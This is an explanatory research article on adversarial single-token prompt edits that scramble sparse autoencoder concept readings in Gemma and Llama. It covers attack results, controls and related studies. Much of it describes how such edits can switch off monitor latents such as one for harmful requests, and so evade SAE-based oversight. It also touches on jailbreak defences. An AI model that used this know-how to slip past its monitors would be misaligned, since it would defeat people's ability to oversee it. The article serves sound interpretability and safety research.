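# How small changes to a prompt alter sparse autoencoder concept readings

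## What a sparse autoencoder reads, and how its stability is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a large language model to find out what the model represents as it processes text. The model works internally with long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. The SAE translates each list into a much shorter list of labelled concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code. Researchers use these readings to study how models work, and some also hope to use them for oversight, for example by monitoring them for deception or dangerous requests.

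For that purpose, the readings have to be stable. If an edit barely changes both the text and how the model processes it, the list of concepts should barely change. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds when someone chooses the edit to disrupt the reading.

### Tokens, hidden states and latents

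Software splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. The hidden state at the end of a sentence therefore carries information about the whole sentence, and changing any one token can alter this hidden state.

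Individual neurons in a language model mostly don't stand for single concepts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One hypothesis about why this happens is superposition, which is the starting point of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), one of the works that brought SAEs to language models. A space of 512 dimensions, the size of the hidden state in one model the paper studied, has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If a model uses only a few concepts at a time, it can represent each one with its own nearly perpendicular direction, at the expense of a little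 interference between them. Each neuron would then take part in many concepts, which would explain why a single neuron responds to unrelated kinds of text.

An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions by learning a large dictionary of them. Each entry is called a latent, or a feature. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, treats a concept as something that a description in ordinary language can pick out, and calls a feature interpretable when its values track the presence or absence of one such concept. Training produces the latent, and a person or another language model labels it afterward by looking at the texts on which it is active.

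Sparse autoencoders are attractive for safety work. Cunningham and colleagues wanted methods that would make models more transparent because AI systems might deceive people. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then found that Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, had latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and security flaws in code. They warned against reading too much into this, because a model can represent lying without lying.

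### Encoding and decoding

Two equations describe the SAE. The first encodes the hidden state h as a list of latent strengths z, and the second decodes z back into an approximate hidden state ĥ:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each latent. The dot product of a row with the hidden state h is large when h points in the same direction as the row. Adding the latent's offset from b_enc gives its score. The function φ then sets most scores to zero to produce z, and the latents that are still nonzero are the reading. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column for each latent, and each column is a direction in the space of hidden states. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its value in z, then adds the results and a constant b_dec to approximate h.

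A typical SAE reading includes only a small fraction of the dictionary's latents. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly one million, four million and 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The reconstructed hidden states accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals, so the readings miss up to 35 per cent of it.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that a good decomposition uses few latents and rebuilds the hidden state accurately, but that for a dictionary of fixed size, improving one usually worsens the other. The usual training objective penalizes reconstruction error and, in most designs, active latents, but it has no term that compares the readings of two similar hidden states. An SAE can therefore do well in training and still give rather different readings for two texts that the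 model treats almost alike.

How easily that happens depends a good deal on φ. Two versions of it matter here.

TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore sets the number of nonzero scores directly, and training needs no penalty to keep it low. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

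JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which the SAE learns in training. It sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged, so a latent that crosses its threshold jumps from zero to a sizeable strength. The number of active latents can vary from token to token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released a large open collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), a successor collection now covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters.

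The choice of rule can affect stability because TopK keeps a fixed number of latents, so a latent can drop out of the reading when another's score rises, even if its own does not change. Under JumpReLU, one latent's score does not affect whether another is kept. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an SAE trained with TopK and switched to JumpReLU for detection, which allowed each latent to be computed independently.

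### A small shift and a changed list

Before φ is applied, a latent's score changes smoothly with the hidden state. If an edit moves the hidden state by a small vector δ, the score changes by the product of the latent's row in W_enc with δ, which is also small. The latent's output can jump when the score crosses the cut-off in φ.

Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 3 has only four latents with scores worth considering, and an edit to the text shifts each score by less than 0.1.

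| Latent | Score, original text | Score, edited text | Active before | Active after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 4.95 | yes | yes |
| B | 3.10 | 3.16 | yes | yes |
| C | 2.02 | 1.96 | yes | no |
| D | 2.00 | 2.05 | no | yes |

C and D have swapped ranks, so the reading changes from A, B, C to A, B, D, and two of the three original latents remain. The rebuilt hidden state ĥ also changes, because the decoder now uses D's direction instead of C's. If the four directions are at right angles to each other and have length one, ĥ moves by about 2.9, although no score moved by more than 0.06.

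A JumpReLU SAE could be more or less stable on the same numbers, depending on its thresholds. All four latents are active before the edit with thresholds of either 1.5 or 1.98. After the edit, all four remain active at 1.5, but C drops out at 1.98. In either design, stability depends on how many latents are close to the cutoff.

### Measuring the change

Let T(x) be the set of the k most active latents on text x. The concept overlap between an original text x and an edited text x′ is the number of latents that T(x) and T(x′) share, divided by k. It is 1 if the sets are identical, 0 if they share no latents, and two thirds in the toy example. Overlap can also be computed between the edited text and a third text on another subject. If the edit raises this overlap, the reading has moved towards a subject the text is not about.

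Overlap is a crude and sometimes harsh measure because it doesn't account for how active each latent is or what it stands for. Losing C, which only just made the list, lowers the overlap as much as losing A, which was by far the most active. Cunningham and colleagues found one latent that is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other latents cover the apostrophes in words like "they'll" and in words like "don't". If an edit swaps one of these for another, the overlap falls, though someone reading the labels would hardly notice. Swapping a latent for weapons with one for gardening lowers the overlap by the same amount, even though it distorts the reading much more.

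Zero is also an unrealistic baseline for the overlap between unrelated texts, because some latents are active on a great deal of text whatever its subject. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents active on more than one token in ten made up less than 0.06 per cent of a dictionary of about 131,000. That is fewer than 80 latents, but a reading may contain only a few dozen, so two unrelated texts can share a fair part of their lists. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for unrelated texts.

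Overlap describes the whole set of active latents, which Li and colleagues call the population level. A monitor often needs a narrower measure, because it may depend on a single latent, such as one for harmful requests. The individual-level measure is whether a chosen latent switches from zero to active or from active to zero, and the success rate is the share of attempts in which it does. The two measures can give different results, because an edit may replace half the active latents but leave the important one in place, or remove that one and almost nothing else.

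### What a label leaves out

The way researchers label latents doesn't ensure that a label predicts how the latent will behave on edited text. For example, a latent labeled "harmful requests" may not stay on after an edit, even if the request is still harmful.

Templeton and colleagues illustrate each latent with examples from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly. Cunningham and colleagues automated the task of describing latents with a method that OpenAI had developed for neurons. A language model writes a description based on texts on which the latent is active, then uses it to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The label's score measures how well the predictions match the actual activity. Labels can be loose; one latent described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match.

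A latent's label can be accurate even if the latent is often inactive on texts that fit the label. For example, a latent labelled "harmful requests" could be active only on harmful requests, yet inactive on half of them. Looking only at the texts that activate the latent would not reveal this. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines feature sensitivity as the probability that a latent active on one text is also active on another with the same relevant meaning.

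Gao and colleagues discuss one such case, a neuron that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score. If a prompt changes from "don't stop" to "please stop", the label still fits the text, but the neuron may no longer be active. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a starker example from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents and their labels. The catalogue described one latent as concerning web development instructions, but texts written to match that description did not activate it at all. Texts written to match a narrower description, which named the Dart programming language and some of its code objects, activated it strongly.

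The label a latent gets also depends on the choice of texts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an older language model. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described people pulling documents and business cards out of cases and pockets. Each collection alone would have given a confident label. SAEs are supposed to improve on neurons, but the same effect appeared for arbitrary directions in BERT's hidden states, and an SAE latent is also a direction.

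Top examples are also easier to interpret than weaker ones. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), judges had to spot the one text in a group that did not activate a given latent. They were up to 20 per cent more accurate when the other texts came from the strongest tenth of activations than when they came from the weakest, though they beat chance in both cases. In the toy example, the strong activations correspond to A, which no small edit would displace. A small edit could switch C and D, but a label drawn from top examples does not describe either latent at the strength where the switch happens.

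### Who gains from a wrong reading

How much this matters depends on who is using the SAE and against whom. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguished cooperative from adversarial contexts for earlier tools that explain single decisions by an algorithm. In a cooperative context, everyone wants the explanation to be right, as when developers debug their own model or a company builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. A context is adversarial when someone gains from a wrong or unhelpful explanation, as in their example of a bank that must explain a loan refusal to a customer who may contest it.

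In that example, the party with a motive to mislead supplies the explanation. With an SAE monitor, that party is more likely to be the person who writes the prompt. Someone who wants a model's help with a forbidden task benefits if the monitor lists a harmless subject, and can keep rewording the prompt until it does. How stable a reading must be therefore depends on its use. A researcher exploring a model can tolerate an occasional wrong reading, and mostly needs to know how often ordinary rewording changes it. A monitor facing an opponent has to remain reliable under the worst edit the opponent can find, even if such edits are rare in normal text.

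Li and colleagues study adversarial changes to prompts. They claim that adding or replacing as little as one token can substantially change which latents appear in an SAE's reading, while hardly affecting the underlying language model. They conclude that SAE readings are fragile and may be ill-suited to monitoring and oversight without further denoising or post-processing.

They posted the first version on 21 May 2025, under the title *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, and a revision on 22 January 2026. The paper then appeared under its present title in the proceedings of EACL 2026, the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, held in Rabat in March. In the abstract, they changed the finding that the edits had little effect on the model's "outputs" (the text it produces) to little effect on its "activations" (its hidden states).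 The new claim is stronger, because a model can produce much the same text from noticeably different hidden states. They also made their conclusion more guarded by adding the condition about denoising and post-processing.

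## What single-token attacks did to Gemma and Llama readings

Li and colleagues built each test from two short texts on different subjects, such as a business headline and a sports headline. They edited one token of the first text and compared the SAE's readings before and after. The second text's reading was the false reading they aimed to produce.

### Four kinds of attack

An untargeted attack only has to move the reading away from the original, while a targeted attack has to move it towards the reading of the second text. In either case, the attacker can try to change the whole list of the most active latents (the population level) or to switch one chosen latent on or off (the individual level).

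For whole lists, an untargeted attack is meant to lower concept overlap with the original from 100 per cent, while a targeted attack is meant to raise the overlap between the two texts above its initial level.

The results of individual-level attacks depend heavily on which latents the attacker chooses. Li and colleagues chose five at a time. In untargeted attacks, they tried to switch off the latents with the highest activation on the original text or switch on those with the lowest. In targeted attacks, they tried to switch on latents that were inactive on the first text but strongly active on the second, or switch off latents with the reverse pattern.

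The attack uses gradients to estimate how changing a token would affect the SAE's scores, then shortlists promising tokens from the model's vocabulary. It runs the model on the shortlisted tokens, keeps the one that comes closest to the goal, and repeats. The attack edits only tokens, not the vectors inside the model, so the result is text that someone could submit. But the search requires the weights of both the model and the SAE.

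### Texts and models

The revised paper covers Google's Gemma-2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU, and Meta's Llama-3-8B with a TopK SAE. The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and 131,000 latents. The texts come from four datasets:

| Dataset | Text under attack | Second text | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | harmful instruction | harmless prompt | 10 to 20 |
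| AG News | business headline | sports headline | 5 to 10 |
| SST2 | positive sentence | negative sentence | 10 to 20 |
| Art and Science | sentence on art or the humanities | sentence on science or technology | 20 to 30 |

One token is a small part of an art sentence, but a tenth to a fifth of a headline.

For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, Li and colleagues used 200 pairs whose readings initially overlapped by less than 30 per cent. They relaxed the limit to 35 per cent for Gemma-2 2B because, they explain, smaller models and their SAEs are worse at distinguishing unrelated texts.

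They added the words "The previous sentence is about" to every text and took the reading at the last token. At that point the model is predicting the sentence's subject, so the hidden state should hold a summary of the sentence and not just traces of its final word. Because all the texts then end in the same five words, even unrelated texts probably share some latents.

A text of n tokens gave n + 1 attacks, one replacing each token and one adding a token at the end. The published figures are averages over all these attacks. A real attacker would try every position and use the best, so the averages understate what that attacker could do. Li and colleagues ran everything on a single 80 GB graphics processor and expect a longer search to do better.

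### What happened to whole readings

Editing one token cut the overlap with the original reading to roughly 20 to 30 per cent. In one case that the revised paper shows in full, two of the five most active latents stayed in the top five and the other three were replaced.

Another example is the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", about an office-supplies retailer that expected to earn less than analysts had forecast. The attack replaced "Depot" with "UITableView", a component that programmers use to show lists in iPhone apps. The overlap fell from 100 to 23.8 per cent. A person would probably take the new word for a glitch and still understand that the headline is about disappointing profits, but would no longer know whose. The word may not be pure noise to the model, however, because a view in programming is an element on a screen, which gives "Views" at the end of the headline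 a second sense related to "UITableView".

After a typical edit, the reading overlapped with the original by 20 to 30 per cent, about as much as the readings of two unrelated texts do. The text pairs in the revised paper overlapped by less than 30 per cent by design. In the 2025 version, where some pairs were above that limit, the art and science sentences overlapped by an average of 32.4 per cent in Llama and 30.1 per cent in Gemma-2 9B.

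Some attacks went further. In the 2025 version, adding one token left an average overlap of only 10.9 per cent on Llama for the art sentences. Latents that an art sentence and a science sentence share can't have much to do with either subject, and more likely reflect the common ending or English prose in general. An edit that also removes those shared latents does more than hide the subject.

Targeted attacks were weaker. A single token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated second text, but given the pairs' initial overlap, the result was still below 60 per cent. Li and colleagues say this is because it is easier to suppress the dominant latents than to activate a particular set of new ones. Suppression may well be enough for someone trying to evade a monitor.

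### What happened to single latents

At the individual level, the revised paper reports that attacks could manipulate over 60 per cent of the selected latents, and about 90 per cent when the aim was to switch them off. The 2025 version has a more detailed breakdown for 300 samples from AG News, with one token added or replaced:

| Attack | Llama, added | Llama, replaced | Gemma-2 9B, added | Gemma-2 9B, replaced |
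|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, whole reading: change in overlap with original | −82.4% | −77.8% | −85.5% | −73.6% |
| Targeted, whole reading: relative change in overlap with second text | +64.5% | +26.3% | +56.2% | +24.8% |
| Untargeted, one latent: switched on | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Untargeted, one latent: switched off | 24.0% | 27.9% | 28.1% | 29.3% |
| Targeted, one latent: switched on | 60.4% | 57.3% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
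| Targeted, one latent: switched off | 95.4% | 88.1% | 83.8% | 92.2% |

The 60 and 90 per cent figures evidently come from targeted attacks. An attack on the latents most active on the original text, whatever they stood for, switched off only about a quarter of them. Li and colleagues explain that many of those latents are active on almost any text. The targeted attacks avoided such latents by using only those that were on for one text and off for the other, which are certain to respond to some change of text.

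The high figure is more relevant to monitoring, because a latent is useful as an alarm only if it is on for some texts and off for others. The attacks switched off latents of this kind about nine times in ten.

The attacks' only consistent failure, shown as zeros in the table, was that they never activated the latents with the lowest activation. Li and colleagues attribute this to dead latents, dictionary entries that no input activates, which Gao and colleagues had found in large SAEs. This is plausible, but the way the latents were selected may also contribute. If they were ranked by their scores from before the cut-off, the lowest-ranked latents also needed the largest increase to activate.

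Switching off a strongly active latent is a different matter from the swaps near the cut-off that a tiny shift can cause. Under JumpReLU, a latent with score s and threshold θ goes to zero only if its score falls by at least s − θ. If w is the latent's row in the encoder matrix, the hidden state must therefore shift by at least

(s − θ) / ‖w‖

Turning off a latent just above its threshold takes almost no change in the hidden state, but turning off one far above it requires the hidden state to move considerably in at least one direction. The success against strongly active latents is therefore hard to explain by the sharp cut-off alone, and some of the change must have been in the model's hidden state itself.

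### Two versions, two sets of targeted results

The largest targeted result in the 2025 version is a 74.5 per cent gain in overlap on Llama, for the art and science sentences. An appendix confirms that this is a relative change. The overlap rose from 32.4 to 56.5 per cent, or by about 24 percentage points. This attack added three tokens, while the others in that version used one.

Replacing a single token had much less effect. In the 2025 version, it produced a relative gain of about 25 to 32 per cent on both models and both datasets, which is nine or ten points for the art and science sentences.

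The revised paper reports that a single-token edit can nearly double the overlap. Its averages cover attacks at every position in the text, and only one attack per text adds a token, so nearly all the averaged attacks are replacements. Replacing a token therefore increased the overlap by about 30 per cent in the earlier version and close to 100 per cent in the revised one. The revised paper does not explain the difference.

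Some of it could come from the choice of pairs, since the same gain in points is a larger relative gain when the starting overlap is lower. But a ten-point gain would double the overlap only for pairs that started at ten per cent, so the selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A more thorough search or the change in data could also have contributed. The main results in the revised paper are for AdvBench, which the 2025 version did not use, although Li and colleagues describe similar trends on the other datasets.

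The untargeted results are much more consistent between the two versions. A single replacement left 15 to 26 per cent of the original reading in the 2025 version and 20 to 30 per cent in the revised paper. The claim that one token can badly disrupt a reading is therefore better supported than the claim that one token can steer it to a chosen subject.

### Other layers, other models, well-labelled latents

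The main experiments read one layer in the middle or later part of each model. The 2025 version also tried other depths, using the art and science sentences and tokens added at the end (three for targeted attacks, one for untargeted):

| Model and layer | Overlap with second text, before | After | Relative gain | Overlap left with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 10 | 41.7% | 57.9% | 39% | 18.3% |
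| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 32.4% | 56.5% | 74% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 21.4% | 51.8% | 142% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 10 | 47.2% | 64.8% | 37% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 36.1% | 57.9% | 60% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 30 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 69% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 40 | 15.7% | 39.1% | 149% | 6.3% |

The overlap that targeted attacks reached fell with depth. Their relative gains were still much larger in deep layers because unrelated texts had less in common there to begin with, as Li and colleagues point out. When they repeated the test on AdvBench for the revised paper, the attacks again worked at every depth they tried, with a slightly lower ceiling.

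Untargeted attacks became more effective with depth. At Gemma's layer 40, adding one token left about six per cent of the original list in place. The 2025 version suggests that small edits can "lead to disproportionate changes in model activations". That explanation is awkward for a paper about fragile SAEs, because it means the hidden states changed along with the reading.

An attacker may not have the weights of the monitored model. To test whether an edit found on one model works on another, Li and colleagues applied edits made for Llama to Gemma-2 9B, and vice versa. They compared only whole readings, because the latents of one model's SAE don't correspond to those of another's. Tokens added to change the Llama SAE's reading lowered the overlap with the original by 89.1 per cent on Llama and by 45.3 per cent, about half as much, on Gemma. Replacements had almost the same effect. In targeted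 attacks, the relative gain from a replacement shrank from about 29 to 15.8 per cent.

It is hard to say how much of this is real transfer. A token chosen for Llama may affect the other model only because it is an odd word, and any odd word would change the reading somewhat. The revised paper compares its attacks with ordinary synonyms, which lowered the overlap by about 30 per cent, but not with strange tokens picked at random, so most of the 45 per cent could come from using any odd word.

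In all these tests, the texts determined which latents were attacked. Li and colleagues also started from latents with clear, consistent meanings on Neuronpedia, the public catalogue. They took sentences that activated these latents most strongly and tried to switch the latents off at the words where Neuronpedia recorded high activation. One latent, at layer 29, responds to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who hurled a radio against a post, changing "several times" to "Mesozoic times" before the verb switched the latent off at "hurled".

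Replacing tokens worked better here than adding them, as expected, because a token added at the end of a sentence can't affect the hidden states of earlier words. These are illustrative examples without a success rate, so they show that a latent with a clear label can still be unstable, but not how often such latents fail.

### Has anyone repeated the attacks?

Nobody outside the group appears to have published a replication. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) cite the result as a challenge to SAEs as monitoring tools, but they test whether an SAE can protect a model from jailbreaks, prompts designed to make it comply with harmful requests. They replaced the hidden state at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and passed that to the later layers. Across six models, the median success rate of a gradient-guided jailbreak fell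 from 55 to about 19 per cent, even when the attacker could optimize against the model with the SAE in place.

A model can resist an attack even if its SAE readings are unstable. The SAE's reconstruction discards detail, which may be enough to disrupt a finely tuned string of tokens. In one test consistent with this explanation, Saiyed and colleagues took strings made for the plain Gemma-2 9B and tried them on versions with different SAEs. The strings succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time when the SAE kept about 11 latents active and 21.2 per cent when it kept about 310.

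The closest thing to independent support comes from a study of ordinary rewording. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small, older model, and checked which latents stayed active when a text was paraphrased. How far a latent's score had been above the cut-off mattered most. Of the latents closest to the cut-off, 94.1 per cent dropped out, compared with 0.6 per cent of those furthest above it. This distance also predicted dropouts at six other depths of GPT-2, and checks on Qwen and Gemma models supported the same account.

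Latents that are active on at least half of all inputs hardly ever dropped out, which agrees with the poor results of attacks on the most active latents. Less common latents dropped out more often, especially when the SAE kept more latents. Raising k, the number kept, from 32 to 128 cut their average chance of staying active after a paraphrase from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent, while dictionary size made little difference. Huang and colleagues left latents active on fewer than one input in 200 out of these averages, and a latent for a narrow subject may be rarer than that.

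These results confirm that readings are unstable when many latents are close to the cut-off, but this doesn't explain the strongest attacks. In GPT-2, paraphrasing almost never removed a latent far above the cut-off, but in Llama and Gemma, a deliberately chosen token switched off about 90 per cent of the strongly active latents that distinguished one subject from another.

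## Whether the language model itself stayed the same

If an edit changes the hidden state, an SAE that reflects the change is working properly. The attacks show a flaw in SAEs in particular only if the model's own representation of the text stayed roughly the same while the list of latents changed. Li and colleagues raised this objection in the 2025 version, where they ran one control, and they added two more in the revised paper. Nobody appears to have published a critique of these controls.

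### What the model wrote about the edited texts

Because every text ended in "The previous sentence is about", the model could complete the sentence and so summarize what it had read. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether the summaries before and after an edit had the same main topic. They sampled 100 successful attacks for each kind of edit and took the majority verdict over five summaries. These are the shares with no significant difference:

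| Model | Texts | One token added | Three tokens added | One token replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Art and Science | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | AG News | 95% | not tested | 96% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Art and Science | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 9B | AG News | 94% | not tested | 95% |

The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels on 98 of 100 pairs, but deciding whether two outputs share a topic is easy. In one example, the text described a woman who paints surreal dreamscapes, and Llama's original summary mentioned a painting of a dream. After the attack added "Radiation-LTE regulatory", the summary focused on the artist's life and gave a birth year. The judge reasonably accepted this as the same topic, but a shift of that size could easily come with a different set of latents.

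In a few cases, the edit also caused the model to misinterpret the text. When the attack added "differential geometryDegrees" to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, Gemma wrote that the sentence was about the geometry of curves and surfaces. An SAE reading that moved towards mathematics would have accurately reflected the model's interpretation.

A good summary is also weak evidence about the hidden state that the SAE read, which came from one layer at the last token. The model can use every earlier token directly as it writes, so it may summarize the text correctly even if that state has changed a great deal. The high pass rates are partly a result of the experiment's design, because Li and colleagues used the summaries to decide how many tokens an attack could change.

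### A probe for one concept

In the revised paper, Li and colleagues instead examined the model's hidden states using linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect one concept each. They used one broad concept per dataset and tested each probe on 600 edited texts. The probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, or about 27 more texts in 600. This is the main support for the revised abstract's claim that the attacks hardly affected the model's activations.

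It is narrower support than the claim needs. A linear probe computes a score

p = u · h + c

and reports the concept if p is above zero. If an edit moves the hidden state h by δ, the score changes by u · δ, so only the part of δ that lies along the probe's direction u makes any difference. The hidden states of models this size have several thousand dimensions, and h can move in all the others without changing p at all. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a shift in a random direction typically has only about 1/63 of its length along u.

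Real edits don't move the hidden state at random, but the attack wasn't designed to move it along u either, because the search chose tokens for their effect on the latents, without using the probe. A search for tokens that make the probe misclassify might have had a much larger effect than 4.5 points. The probes still worked after the attack, which shows that one concept was still readable in the hidden state but doesn't show that the hidden state stayed the same.

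### How far did the hidden state move?

An SAE is a fixed function of the hidden state. It has no other access to the text, so identical hidden states give identical readings, and any change in the latents requires some change in the hidden state. The dispute is therefore about proportion. The natural measure is the relative shift

‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

where h′ is the hidden state after the edit. Neither version of the paper reports this or any other distance between hidden states.

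Measuring how far the hidden state moved would help explain the attack that replaced "Depot" with "UITableView" in the "Office Depot" headline. If the new word moved the hidden state no further than a synonym would, the SAE greatly exaggerated a small change. If the hidden state moved about as far as the distance to an unrelated headline, the SAE's readings correctly reflected a large change.

An SAE can exaggerate a change in the model's hidden state. With TopK and JumpReLU, the ratio between the change in the latents and the change in the hidden state has no upper limit, because the slightest shift can switch a latent at the cut-off on or off. Other designs can have a limit. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves one for an SAE with a modified training objective, though it applies to the ideal mapping that the encoder learns to approximate. How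 much the SAEs exaggerated changes in the attacks has to be measured.

Some evidence from outside the paper suggests that readings follow hidden states fairly closely. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared latent overlap with people's ratings of how typical a word is of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). For most categories the two were essentially uncorrelated. Overlap was more closely related to the similarity of the model's hidden states, though still imperfectly. Nobody had chosen these words to disrupt the SAE, so the result doesn't show what happened under attack. But it is a reason not to assume that a hidden state was stable just because a person would find two texts similar.

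### Synonyms and stranger words

In the remaining control, Li and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym. The edited text kept 66 to 73 per cent of the original reading, compared with 20 to 30 per cent after an attack, and none of the individually selected latents switched on or off. Changing a token evidently doesn't always alter SAE readings as much as an attack does.

But the attack tokens differ from synonyms in several ways. Unlike a synonym, "UITableView" neither keeps the meaning nor fits the sentence, and the search had selected it as especially disruptive. Neither version included a test with random tokens, which would have helped separate these effects.

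The 2025 version's transfer tests are a rough substitute. Tokens chosen to attack one model lowered the overlap only about half as much on the other. The transferred tokens were probably at least as disruptive as random ones, since some of the attack may have carried over. So the tokens' oddness alone probably doesn't explain most of the drop in overlap, and the search made a large difference.

The search doesn't show why a token changes the latents a lot. The token may move the hidden state unusually far, or it may move it only a short way but in a direction to which the SAE is unusually sensitive. Only the second would be a fault of the SAE.

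An unmatched control can make SAE latents seem more selective than they are. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) examined SAEs on models trained on EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp. Some latents seemed to respond specially to the removal of alpha waves, a common rhythm in these recordings, but much of that preference disappeared once the comparison edits distorted the signal by the same amount. The paper notes that edits to text may also differ, in the number of tokens or in how far they move the model's representation, and that the effect on conclusions about SAEs needs direct testing. The synonym control matches the attacks on the number of tokens but not on how far they move the representation.

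### An unequal comparison

The probe and the SAE also had different tasks. The probe was trained on labelled examples to predict one broad property, and it passed if its prediction stayed the same. The SAE passed only if its k most active latents stayed the same, regardless of what they represented. Most of those latents could be replaced, and the new set could still contain enough information to predict the property.

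A fair test would train a second classifier for the same concept on the latents and run both classifiers on the same edited texts. Ideally, the attacker would also search for edits against each classifier separately. The paper doesn't include a classifier trained on latents.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to such a test, though they used ordinary edits rather than an attacker's. They trained classifiers on SAE latents to recognize harmful prompts, using 1,200 labelled prompts and one SAE each for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then froze the classifiers and tested them on new prompts with six kinds of edit, such as adding an irrelevant sentence at the start, changing the format, adding punctuation or substituting a word.

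The classifiers' AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of edit. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between 4.2 and 9.5 per cent of the decisions changed.

The lists of active latents changed far more. In a separate experiment with 1,000 everyday prompts and 27 SAEs, Mei and Ma found that 87 per cent of the original latents stayed active after a word substitution and 81 per cent after a change of punctuation, but only 51 to 55 per cent after added context or a new format. The two experiments used different prompts and mostly different SAEs, so their figures can't be compared text by text. Still, they suggest that a classifier that uses only the latents can still work when the list changes a lot.

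Each classifier adds up evidence from many latents (415 for Gemma and 862 for Llama), so losing a few often matters little, and gains elsewhere can cancel the losses. A decision flips when the combined change exceeds the prompt's original distance from the classifier's threshold. That distance alone was a good guide to which prompts would fail repeatedly. When Mei and Ma restored about 20 of the most consistently changing latents to their original values, roughly 72 per cent of the errors on edited prompts disappeared.

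A stable classifier beside an unstable list can therefore arise within the SAE's own output, although Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to a difference between the model and its SAE. Latents might still fail the fair test. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites earlier negative results in which probes trained on latents did poorly on texts unlike their training data, and a sentence with "UITableView" in the middle is unlike most training data.

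### Does a small edit make a small change in meaning?

The paper's theory has its own way of deciding when a reading ought to stay the same. Li and colleagues suppose that there is a true mapping f_c from each text to the concepts it contains, and they assume that this mapping is bi-Lipschitz:

L₁ · d_x(x, x′) ≤ d_c(f_c(x), f_c(x′)) ≤ L₂ · d_x(x, x′)

Here d_x is the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, d_c is the distance in meaning, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. In words, the difference in meaning between two texts is small when they differ by few tokens and large when they differ by many. Li and colleagues justify this by observing that small edits typically shift the meaning only slightly and gradually.

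The left-hand side fails for synonyms. If two different texts mean exactly the same thing, d_c is zero while d_x is at least one, so no positive L₁ works. The mismatch is larger for a paraphrase that replaces every word.

The right-hand side holds only if L₂ is large enough to allow for one-token edits that reverse a claim, such as adding "not" to "The drug is safe". If there is a greatest possible distance in meaning, D, then setting L₂ = D satisfies the inequality for every pair of texts. But the inequality then allows a one-token edit to change the meaning by as much as D, so it no longer implies that the reading should stay the same.

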